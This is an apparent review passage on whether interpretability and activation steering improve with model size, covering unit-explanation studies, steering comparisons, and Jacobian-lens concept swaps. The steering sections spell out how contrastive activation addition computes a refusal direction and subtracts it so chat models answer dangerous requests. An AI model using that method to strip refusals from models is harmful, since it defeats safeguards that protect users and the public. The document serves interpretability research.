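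Later researchers have mostly changed which units they explain or how they explain them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar procedure to dictionary entries, which may correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do. *NeuronScope* (2026) keeps the neurons but uses several cooperating language models to explain those with more than one meaning. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the units of feed-forward blocks are almost as interpretable as dictionary entries. If so, the low scores for neurons may be due more to the early explanations than to the neurons themselves. To find out whether scores still fall with model size, researchers would have to apply one of the newer methods to a whole model family, at matched relative depths.

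*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used human judgements to compare nine image classifiers with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah had found unusually easy to interpret. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered about 84 randomly chosen units in each model and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were significant. The newest architectures scored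 slightly below GoogLeNet, and neither more parameters nor more training images helped. Artificial images, which researchers optimise to activate a unit as strongly as possible, were less useful than photographs for all the models tested with them.

Even the 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models using slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. It fell almost to chance when the examples were artificial images.

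These results are evidence against the steady improvement with scale that the rising part of Olah's curve would predict, but only for single units. If larger models represent cleaner concepts along directions that don't line up with units, this test would not detect them. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that other explanation methods might lead to different conclusions. The range of model sizes is also narrow. The largest model has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and it is tiny compared with current language models.

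A later comparison of six vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), also found no evidence that more capable models are easier to interpret. The correlations between classification accuracy and three measures of human interpretability were between −0.48 and −0.60, and none was significant. The paper concludes that performance and interpretability are largely unrelated. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate decline in interpretability as accuracy rises.

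Having people test every unit would soon become too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, would cost about $1.1 million.

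## Whether steering works better in larger models

Researchers have rarely tested steering on several sizes of one model family, and their results conflict. A steering vector for refusal had less effect in larger Llama 2 models, but most steering methods worked better in the larger of two Gemma 2 models. Larger models also tend to stay coherent under stronger steering. In studies that compared the two, asking for the behaviour in the prompt usually gave a better balance between success and side effects than steering did.

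### How contrastive activation addition works

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) derives a steering direction from pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) used CAA to steer refusal in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Both prompts in a pair contain the same dangerous request, such as "Can you help me steal money?", and the same two answers, labelled (A) and (B), one of which refuses and one of which complies. One prompt ends with the letter of the refusal and the other with the letter of the compliant answer.

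The researchers run both prompts through the model and record the residual-stream vector at the last token in every layer. At a given layer, the difference for pair i is

d_i = h_i(refuse) − h_i(comply).

They then average the differences over all pairs to get a vector m. The average keeps what the differences have in common, while the rest largely cancels. For example, if two pairs have the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3), the average is (4, 0). It is shorter than either difference, so Ali and colleagues scale it back up to their average length:

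v = m × (average of ‖d_i‖) / ‖m‖.

Both differences in the example have length 5, which gives v = (5, 0).

Finally, the researchers choose one layer and add s·v to the activation of every token there, where s is the steering strength. Ali and colleagues added the vector (s = 1) to steer towards refusal and subtracted it (s = −1) to steer away. They tried every layer in turn and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed on new questions.

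### A weaker effect in larger Llama 2 models

The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak change. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, or 21, 9 and 8 percentage points. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between 7B and 13B. A formula with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so the fit can't confirm that the decline is exponential (see the section on when a trend counts as a scaling law).

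Subtracting the vector had a stronger effect than adding it at all three sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest that training had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, which left more room to move down than up. If a model chooses the refusing answer 90% of the time, steering can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points but lower it by up to 90. Differences in the starting rate between models could also look like an effect of size (see the section on how to weigh a success rate).

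Ali and colleagues guess that steering declines because larger models do more computation after the layer where the vector is added, and so "drown out" the vector. They found that steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers. The 7B, 13B and 70B models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so about 19, 24 and 48 layers remain after that point. If later layers drowned out the vector, the biggest drop should come between 13B and 70B, where the number of remaining layers doubles. But the fitted curve falls by 12 points between 7B and 13B and by only one point between 13B and 70B.

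### Whether the coefficient matched the activations

The vector may also have been too short for the larger models. Ali and colleagues matched its length to the typical difference between paired prompts, but did not report how that compares with the length of the activations. Recent language models normalise each activation before an attention or feed-forward block uses it, so its direction matters more than its length, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 50 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 200 by only 1.4 degrees. The same vector would have a much smaller effect in the model with longer activations, even if both models represented refusal equally cleanly.

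There is still an argument for the vector length that Ali and colleagues chose, since it moves an activation about as far as the model's own activations differ between refusing and complying. With vectors of that length, the larger models did respond less. They might respond as much as the 7B model to a longer vector, which Ali and colleagues list as a next experiment. They tested only refusal, using multiple-choice questions, so the trend could differ for other behaviours or for free text.

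### Larger models are harder to break

Vu and Nguyen avoid the problem of length by rotating the activation. They choose a plane spanned by two perpendicular directions of length 1, b₁ and b₂, where b₁ is the refusal direction. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, steering to the angle θ gives

h_new = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

For example, if the plane consists of the first two entries and h is (3, 4, 12), then p has length 5. Steering to an angle of 0 gives (5, 0, 12), which keeps the total length at 13 and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged.

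The six models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every steering angle. The 3B Llama and Qwen models often became incoherent over a wide range of angles. The Qwen model, for example, produced refusal phrases mainly in Chinese although the prompts were in English.

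Vu and Nguyen attribute this to feature interference: a smaller model has less capacity, so the plane that contains refusal is more likely to contain other features too. This fits the argument that larger models have more room to keep features separate, but they didn't measure the overlap between features. A version of the method that rotates only activations already pointing towards refusal mostly prevented the incoherence. Even with this version, the Qwen 3B model scored lower on general tests at angles between 160 and 280 degrees.

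Hao and colleagues (2025) also found that contrastive steering damages larger models less. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same in a comparison of Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of coefficients that produced no degenerate text. They rejected a range if the text became too repetitive or if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, rose by more than 20%. The limits lay between 0.008 and 0.06 in the 4B model and between 0.02 and 0.1 in the 12B model, in units that correct for differences in magnitude between layers.

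A model that tolerates stronger steering may respond less to steering in general, including in the intended direction. Larger models could therefore be harder to break for the same reason that the refusal vector had less effect in them. To distinguish better steering from a weaker overall response, researchers need to choose the best strength for each model, then compare both the intended change and the damage.

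### Nineteen steering methods in two Gemma 2 models

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen of the methods change activations, two use prompts and two retrain weights. The task was to work a concept into the answers to unrelated questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept (C), relevance to the question (I) and fluency (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

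3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any grade is zero. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0.

Yang and colleagues ran each method on each model at the strength that gave the highest average combined score. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered model for English questions and 50 concepts. Difference of means is the method closest to CAA. SSV and RePS train a vector to produce the desired responses. A-PSR learns directions in every layer and adjusts its strength to each activation. Another language model wrote the instruction used in the prompting row.

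| Method | Gain in concept expression, 2B → 9B | Loss of relevance, 2B → 9B | Loss of fluency, 2B → 9B | Gain in combined score, 2B → 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.38 | 0.26 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| SSV | 0.71 → 0.19 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.06 |
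| RePS | 0.92 → 1.39 | 0.48 → 0.66 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.41 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.95 → 1.18 |
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.08 | 0.11 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.84 → 1.03 |

The combined gain was higher in the 9B model for 16 of the 19 activation methods, although some of the differences were tiny. In a separate test with 24 labelled examples per concept, the gain was higher for 18 of the 19. The improvement came mostly from stronger expression of the concept. Relevance fell more in the larger model for ten methods and less for nine.

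The choice of layer probably explains part of the improvement. Single-layer methods used layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% through the 9B model. If Gemma 2 resembles Llama 2, where steering worked best at about 40%, layer 20 was a better choice in the 9B model. A-PSR doesn't depend on this choice because it acts on every layer. Its combined gain rose by 0.23, while the gain for a version that acts only on layer 20 rose by 0.61, from 0.32 to 0.93. The larger model therefore still seems easier to steer with A-PSR when every layer is used, but the advantage is much smaller.

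Steering also carried over to other languages better in the 9B model. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-means method, the 2B model kept 46% of its combined gain in English, and the 9B model kept 88%. Of the eight activation methods with a usable figure for both models, seven kept more of the gain in the larger one. This fits Anthropic's finding that the larger of two Claude models shared more features between languages.

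Differences between model families can be as large as those between sizes. Of Vu and Nguyen's six models, Gemma 2 9B was one of the larger ones but responded least to rotation. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on models from many families. The methods did not improve many of the models and made some worse.

### Side effects in larger models

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues also measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias, refusal of harmless requests and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. They expressed each of eleven measures as a share of its range and averaged the losses. Across the full set of 500 concepts, A-PSR steered the 9B model slightly more strongly than the 2B model, raising concept expression by 1.30 points compared with 1.20, but the average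 loss was also slightly larger, at 0.12 compared with 0.11. In both models, side effects generally grew with the strength of steering.

A small model may also have less ability to lose. If it answers 28% of four-choice questions correctly, its score can fall by only three points before it reaches chance, whereas a model that starts at 70% can lose 45. Yang and colleagues found that in the 9B model, a method that did badly on one measure of side effects tended to do badly on the others, but this pattern was weaker in the 2B model. They suspect that steering disrupts abilities that several tests share, and that the 2B model already fails too many of the harder questions for the disruption to show.

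Some side effects reflect entanglement between particular concepts. In the 2B model, weak steering with some methods slightly improved accuracy on a test of general knowledge. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the improvement disappeared or became a loss, whereas the effect of a general disturbance would not depend on the direction.

Ong and colleagues measured such interactions for 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and had a language model grade the resulting text on all 67, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. A side effect is the change in another behaviour's grade over the usable range of strengths. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, 4B and 12B, as well as Qwen2.5 7B. In both Gemma models they steered slightly less than halfway through the layers, which avoids the problem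 with layer 20.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering could reliably change | 52 of 67 | 52 of 67 | 47 of 67 |
| Significant side effects among tested pairs | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |

The larger Gemma model was therefore no more steerable by this count, and it had about 50% more side effects. The smallest detectable effects were similar in the two models, so a more sensitive test doesn't explain the difference. Stronger steering may explain it, since the usable range of coefficients was generally wider in the 12B model. For this reason, Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model. Dividing each side effect by the change in the steered behaviour would give a fairer comparison. If steering for concision shortened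 answers twice as much in the 12B model and also doubled the loss of apparent expertise, the two behaviours would be no more entangled than in the 4B model.

The overall pattern of side effects was similar at both sizes. In each of the three models, about 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. For example, steering towards initiative also made answers more explanatory and less concise. Random directions hardly changed the grades, so disturbing the models does not by itself explain the pattern.

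These results also show that cosines between concept directions predict side effects poorly. Cosine is symmetric, but the effects of steering often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Even after a correction for the uneven spread of activations, cosines explained only about 22% of the variation in side effects in the 4B model and 23% in the 12B model. So a fall in the average cosine as models grow would be weak evidence that steering has fewer side effects in larger models.

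### Success, coherence and plain prompting

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) define the intervention success rate as how often a feature appears in the output after a researcher increases it inside the model. They used ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". An attempt succeeds if the topic's word or phrase occurs in the 30 tokens the model generates.

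They plot this rate against coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. A language model graded coherence, and its grades agreed well with those of human raters. To compare methods whose coefficients have different meanings, they also measured the size of each edit as

‖h_new − h‖ / ‖h‖,

the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. A comparison across model sizes could use the same measure, which would solve the problem with the Llama 2 experiment.

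Success rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off, while very large edits led to endless repetition. The best interpretability method on most models was the logit lens, which treats the score of each vocabulary token as a feature. The logit lens and a trained variant, the tuned lens, reached success rates of about 50% and 60%, with coherence close to that of unsteered text. The test suits these methods because they directly raise the score of the word that counts as success. Linear probes had classified the topics with 100% accuracy but needed much larger edits, so a direction that classified a topic accurately wasn't necessarily good for steering.

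Prompting produced more coherent text than any of these methods at a similar success rate. It also generally did better on religious language, gendered language and writing in French, most clearly on French. Bhalla and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, so they did not compare different sizes of model within the same family. Prompting was not feasible for GPT-2.

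Steering falls furthest behind prompting when the instruction is specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared instructions at three levels of detail, from "express enthusiasm" to "use the word hooray". They combined grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency into a score from 0 to 4. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the difference of means scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific, while prompting stayed around 3. Trends were similar in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These three models are too close in size and too different in origin to show an effect of scale.

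Only the Gemma 2 comparison shows how the gap between steering and prompting changes within a model family. The combined gain from prompting rose by 0.18 between 2B and 9B. Five of the 19 activation methods, including RePS and A-PSR, improved by more than that, while the difference of means improved by 0.13 and fell slightly further behind prompting. Larger models may follow instructions better, so a steering method can improve with scale even as the gap between it and prompting widens.

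A-PSR had a higher combined score than prompting in both models, but every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a greater average loss on the eleven measures of side effects. This didn't depend much on how the measures were weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and for each model, in more than 99.8% of the sets, no other method beat prompting on both expression and side effects. Steering still has the advantage that its strength can be adjusted, and the strongest methods can express a concept more than a prompt does. These results are all for ordinary models; the section on models trained to be interpretable covers steering in Steerling-8B.

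## Replacing a concept in the middle of a model's reasoning

Steering can push a model's output towards a concept without showing that the model uses that concept when it reasons. A more direct test of whether it does is to swap one concept for another while the model is reasoning through a two-step question. Swaps changed the answer as predicted in 54% of attempts on the smallest of three Claude models and in 70% on the other two. Tests on open models gave mixed results and cover too few sizes within any one family to show a trend.

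### A question with an unspoken step

A model could complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" in two steps, first identifying the animal as a spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. It could also have memorised a link between webs and the number eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so we can't tell from the output which method the model used.

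A concept swap can test whether the later layers look up the number of legs for whatever animal the earlier layers identified. If they do, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced this version of the swap, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer this way.

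The experiment requires a direction for "spider" in the middle layers. The logit lens, which did well in the steering tests by Bhalla and colleagues, applies the model's output matrix directly to an earlier activation. This works in late layers but often produces noise in earlier ones, because the layers in between change how the model encodes concepts.

*J-Space* compares the logit lens with Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appears at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws". The experiment did not test replacing the concept.

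### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction at every layer. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later in the text.

To compute these directions, Anthropic's researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t would affect the final-layer activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final-layer activation per unit of change in entry j of the layer-ℓ activation.

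A Jacobian from a single text mixes the general effect of a concept with its use in that text. In the question about webs, for example, a little more "spider" might mainly make "eight" more likely. To isolate the general effect, the researchers average over many texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)].

E is the average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. Multiplying J_ℓ by the output matrix W_U, which converts final activations into token scores, gives a matrix with one row per token. The row for "spider" is that token's direction at layer ℓ.

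To read an activation h_ℓ, one computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's own normalisation step and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the concepts that the lens finds in the activation. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so that it changes nothing.

Suppose activations have two entries. On average, the later layers keep both entries and add twice the first to the second, so J_ℓ has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). If the output matrix reads "spider" from the second entry alone, its row for that token is (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens direction is

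(0, 1) J_ℓ = (2, 1).

Ignoring normalisation, the Jacobian lens gives an activation of (1, 0) a "spider" reading of 2, while the logit lens gives it 0. The logit lens does not detect the concept because the later layers have not yet copied it to the entry that the output matrix uses.

Even when averaged over only ten text samples, the Jacobian lens found intermediate concepts in Claude better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer where the Jacobian lens shows the step before it. In all three Claude models tested, swapping concepts along Jacobian lens directions also succeeded more often than swapping them along directions from the other two lenses.

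### Swaps in three Claude models

The main test used 50 two-step factual questions with known intermediate concepts. For each question, the researchers picked a random replacement from the same category, such as another animal, and applied the swap formula from the first section at every token position. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement.

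The success rate was 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one swap per question, that would be 27 successes out of 50 for Haiku and 35 for each of the others. Haiku is the smallest of the three, but Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't plot these rates against size. The success rate also depends on the choice of questions. On a set of 90 two-step questions, the same kind of swap succeeded 60% of the time. That is ten points below Sonnet's rate on the set of 50, compared with a gap of 16 points between Haiku and Sonnet.

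A swap could succeed even if the model doesn't reason in two steps. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "eight", in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would also insert some "six". The researchers therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself, starting at different depths in Sonnet. If the intermediate swap worked only by inserting part of the answer, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that Sonnet uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

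Another experiment tested whether the lens finds the part of a representation that matters to the model's reasoning. For each of the 90 questions, the researchers built a direction for the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a part that up to 25 lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The reconstructed part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the lens coordinates of the original concept at their normal values, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%.

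This result makes probes harder to compare across model sizes. If only the remainder became clearer as models grew, probe accuracy could rise without swaps becoming more reliable.

The paper also gives examples beyond factual recall:

- **Rhyme.** After a line ending in "night", Sonnet planned to end the next line with "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.
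- **Translation.** Sonnet answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small" with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the English concepts "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
- **Arithmetic.** While Opus calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49 in successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used these values at roughly the same depths.

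The researchers studied large production models and leave open how these representations depend on size. They write that smaller models might have an equally rich set of representations, a proportionally smaller set, a less reliable one or none. But when they told the three Claude models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in the larger models. Larger models may hold concepts more clearly in the middle layers, or they may just follow the instruction better.

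### Concepts that resist replacement

A single swap should work for many questions if the model has one reusable representation of a concept. To test this, the researchers used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Four concepts give 12 ordered pairs, each tested on four kinds of question, so there were 48 swaps per category and 192 in total.

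In one case, swapping France for China correctly changed all three answers, to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Overall, 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%). The success rate was lower than in the two-step test, even though the concept was stated in the question and the model had less to infer.

Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Countries were the most strongly represented and the easiest to swap, while number words were weakly represented and hard to swap. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers separately, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

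A lens with one direction per token also has trouble with names that span several tokens. Replacing the fragment "tch" with "beeth" doesn't turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven. The researchers built an alternative, the template lens, from the average activation just before a model would write a given word. When they asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, using the template lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. In a test with 112 pairs of concepts, success with the Jacobian lens dropped sharply for words of more than one token, but success with the template lens did not. A larger model could therefore appear harder to edit just because a test includes more concepts with long names.

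Swapping a concept doesn't change every way the model uses it. The researchers gave Sonnet eight passages without naming their language. After they swapped the concept of Spanish for French inside the model, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model evidently keeps information about the language in more than one form, and the swap replaces only one of them. So even when a swap reliably changes the model's answers to questions about a concept, the original concept may still influence other things the model does.

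Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason for this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which of them will be relevant later in the text. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept along one direction that they can all read. If only one circuit uses a piece of information, storing it in the shared form is less useful, and swapping the shared direction may not affect that circuit.

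Nanda also expects errors in the lens directions to matter more for interventions than for reading. An imprecise direction removes only part of the old concept. A stronger intervention removes more of it but also adds more of the error. This may be why doubling the strength helped with some of the 192 swaps but left nearly half of them unsuccessful.

### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They computed the lens from 25 text samples instead of 1,000. For swaps, they measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer rather than the share of swaps that succeeded, so their swap results can't be compared with Anthropic's 54% and 70%.

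| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of | Weak but positive effect of swaps |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Questions across languages | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to a test that allowed only one correct answer |
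| Two-step factual questions | Intermediate swaps had some effect, but answer swaps always did better |
| Rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept in Sonnet took effect before swapping the answer did, which was the evidence for two separate steps. The Qwen results lack this evidence because swapping the answer was more effective throughout.

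Nanda's explanation is that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. Many used pairs such as France and Paris, and a model might represent Paris roughly as "French" plus "capital city". It could then name the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining those two clues, without first identifying the country.

Suppose an activation has three entries, for "French", "Chinese" and "capital city", in that order. The score for Paris is the sum of the "French" and "capital city" entries, and the score for Beijing is the sum of the "Chinese" and "capital city" entries. For the champagne question, the activation is (1, 0, 1), which gives Paris 2 and Beijing 1. Swapping "French" for "Chinese" changes it to (0, 1, 1), which gives Paris 1 and Beijing 2, so the answer changes to Beijing even though the model only adds entries and has no lookup step.

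If Nanda is right, comparing models of different sizes becomes harder. Smaller models can answer only the easier two-step questions, and these may also be the ones a model can solve by adding up clues. Using the same easy questions for every model would keep the comparison fair but would no longer test two-step reasoning. Using harder questions would leave the small models with few correct answers to intervene on.

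For rhymes and arithmetic, Nanda suggests either Qwen was less capable or his team made a mistake. He still considers the paper's main claim well supported and says his team replicated its core. He gives particular weight to experiments such as the rhyme swap, whose results are hard to explain by a simple association between two words.

The team also computed a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active on each token. Computing the lens took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors and used only four text samples. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, but Nanda notes that the team did not test it thoroughly. He gives no separate swap results for this model, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether swaps work better at that size.

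The Qwen experiments also show that the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, and steering away from them made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. Nanda suspects that other models have similar concepts that a lens limited to single English tokens can't show. So two models could appear to have different concepts partly because their tokenizers divide text differently.

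### Five models below two billion parameters

In July 2026, an independent researcher posted an informal test of the same method on much smaller models, run on a home computer and free cloud services. The test covered two sizes of GPT-2 (2019), two sizes of Qwen3 (2025), and the base version of the larger Qwen3 model, which was not trained to follow instructions. The researcher fitted a separate Jacobian lens to each model from 100 documents, asked each model 90 two-step questions, and attempted swaps only on the questions it answered correctly.

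| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 8 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Intermediate concept readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| New answer ranked first after the swap | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |
| New answer among the top five | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 8 | 20 of 28 | 27 of 37 |

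None of the 22 swaps in GPT-2 worked, although the intermediate concept was readable in 13 of them. In the Qwen3 models, 38% to 49% of swaps worked. The researcher concluded that modern pretraining, rather than parameter count or instruction training, determines whether swaps work.

The results suggest that instruction training isn't necessary, since the base model had the highest success rate. They are much weaker evidence against an effect of size. Even the larger GPT-2 model has fewer parameters than the smallest Qwen3 model, so a threshold between 355 and 600 million parameters would explain the difference between the families equally well. Within Qwen3, the rates at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were nearly the same, at 38% and 39%, but the smaller model's rate is based on only eight attempts.

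"Modern pretraining" also combines several changes. The researcher acknowledges that the training data, architecture and tokenizer all changed between the two families. Qwen3's developers also used far more training text, which is a form of scale. Even if parameters matter little, then, the test does not rule out an effect of training tokens.

The GPT-2 result has at least two other possible explanations. One is a lack of knowledge, as with the 2B Gemma model. The GPT-2 models answered only 8% and 17% of the two-step questions correctly, so they may often not have known the answer that fits the replacement. Another is that the lens found the wrong directions. Its top directions captured no more of the variation in activations than chance in GPT-2, but about twice as much as chance in Qwen3. GPT-2 might still represent intermediate concepts in a form that can be replaced, along directions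 this lens doesn't find.

The Qwen3 successes need a further check too. The researcher did not report comparing intermediate swaps with answer swaps, the test that undermined the two-step interpretation in Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of the successful swaps may therefore have worked by changing a shared clue such as "French". According to *J-Space*, the website Neuronpedia has published the Jacobian lenses needed for such tests for dozens of larger open models. Testing several Qwen3 sizes with both kinds of swap would separate the effect of size from that of model family much better than a comparison with GPT-2.

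### Earlier evidence from binding

An earlier result points to a size threshold within model families. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt studied how language models track which attribute belongs to which object, for instance when a text mentions a green square and a blue circle. They found that models add matching vectors, which they called binding IDs, to the representations of an object and its attribute. By intervening on these vectors, they could change which attribute the model assigned to each object. They observed the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

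This comparison is within model families, so it is better evidence for an effect of size than the contrast between GPT-2 and Qwen3. But the mechanism may appear only once a model is large enough to do the task at all, and the threshold would then reflect capability rather than cleaner concepts. Binding also differs from the swaps in Claude. A binding ID links two things that the prompt mentions, whereas the spider question requires the model to supply a concept that the prompt leaves out. As models get larger, they might gain one ability well before the other. The Gemma 2 experiments in the section on separation are closer to the Claude swaps because the patched country was also unstated. In those experiments, the effect was much weaker in the 2B model than in the 27B model.

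## How to weigh a success rate against the size of the model

A higher success rate in a larger model doesn't by itself show that its concepts are easier to change. The difference can also come from chance, which questions count as attempts, the unit of measurement, or a better-adjusted intervention. Even a real difference can matter for one purpose and not for another. A method that improves quickly with size may be better to develop, even if a method with a higher success rate today may be safer to rely on.

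### Chance

The swap tests on small GPT-2 and Qwen3 models show how little we can conclude from a few attempts. Three successes in eight attempts give an estimate of the true rate, which is the success rate on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate.

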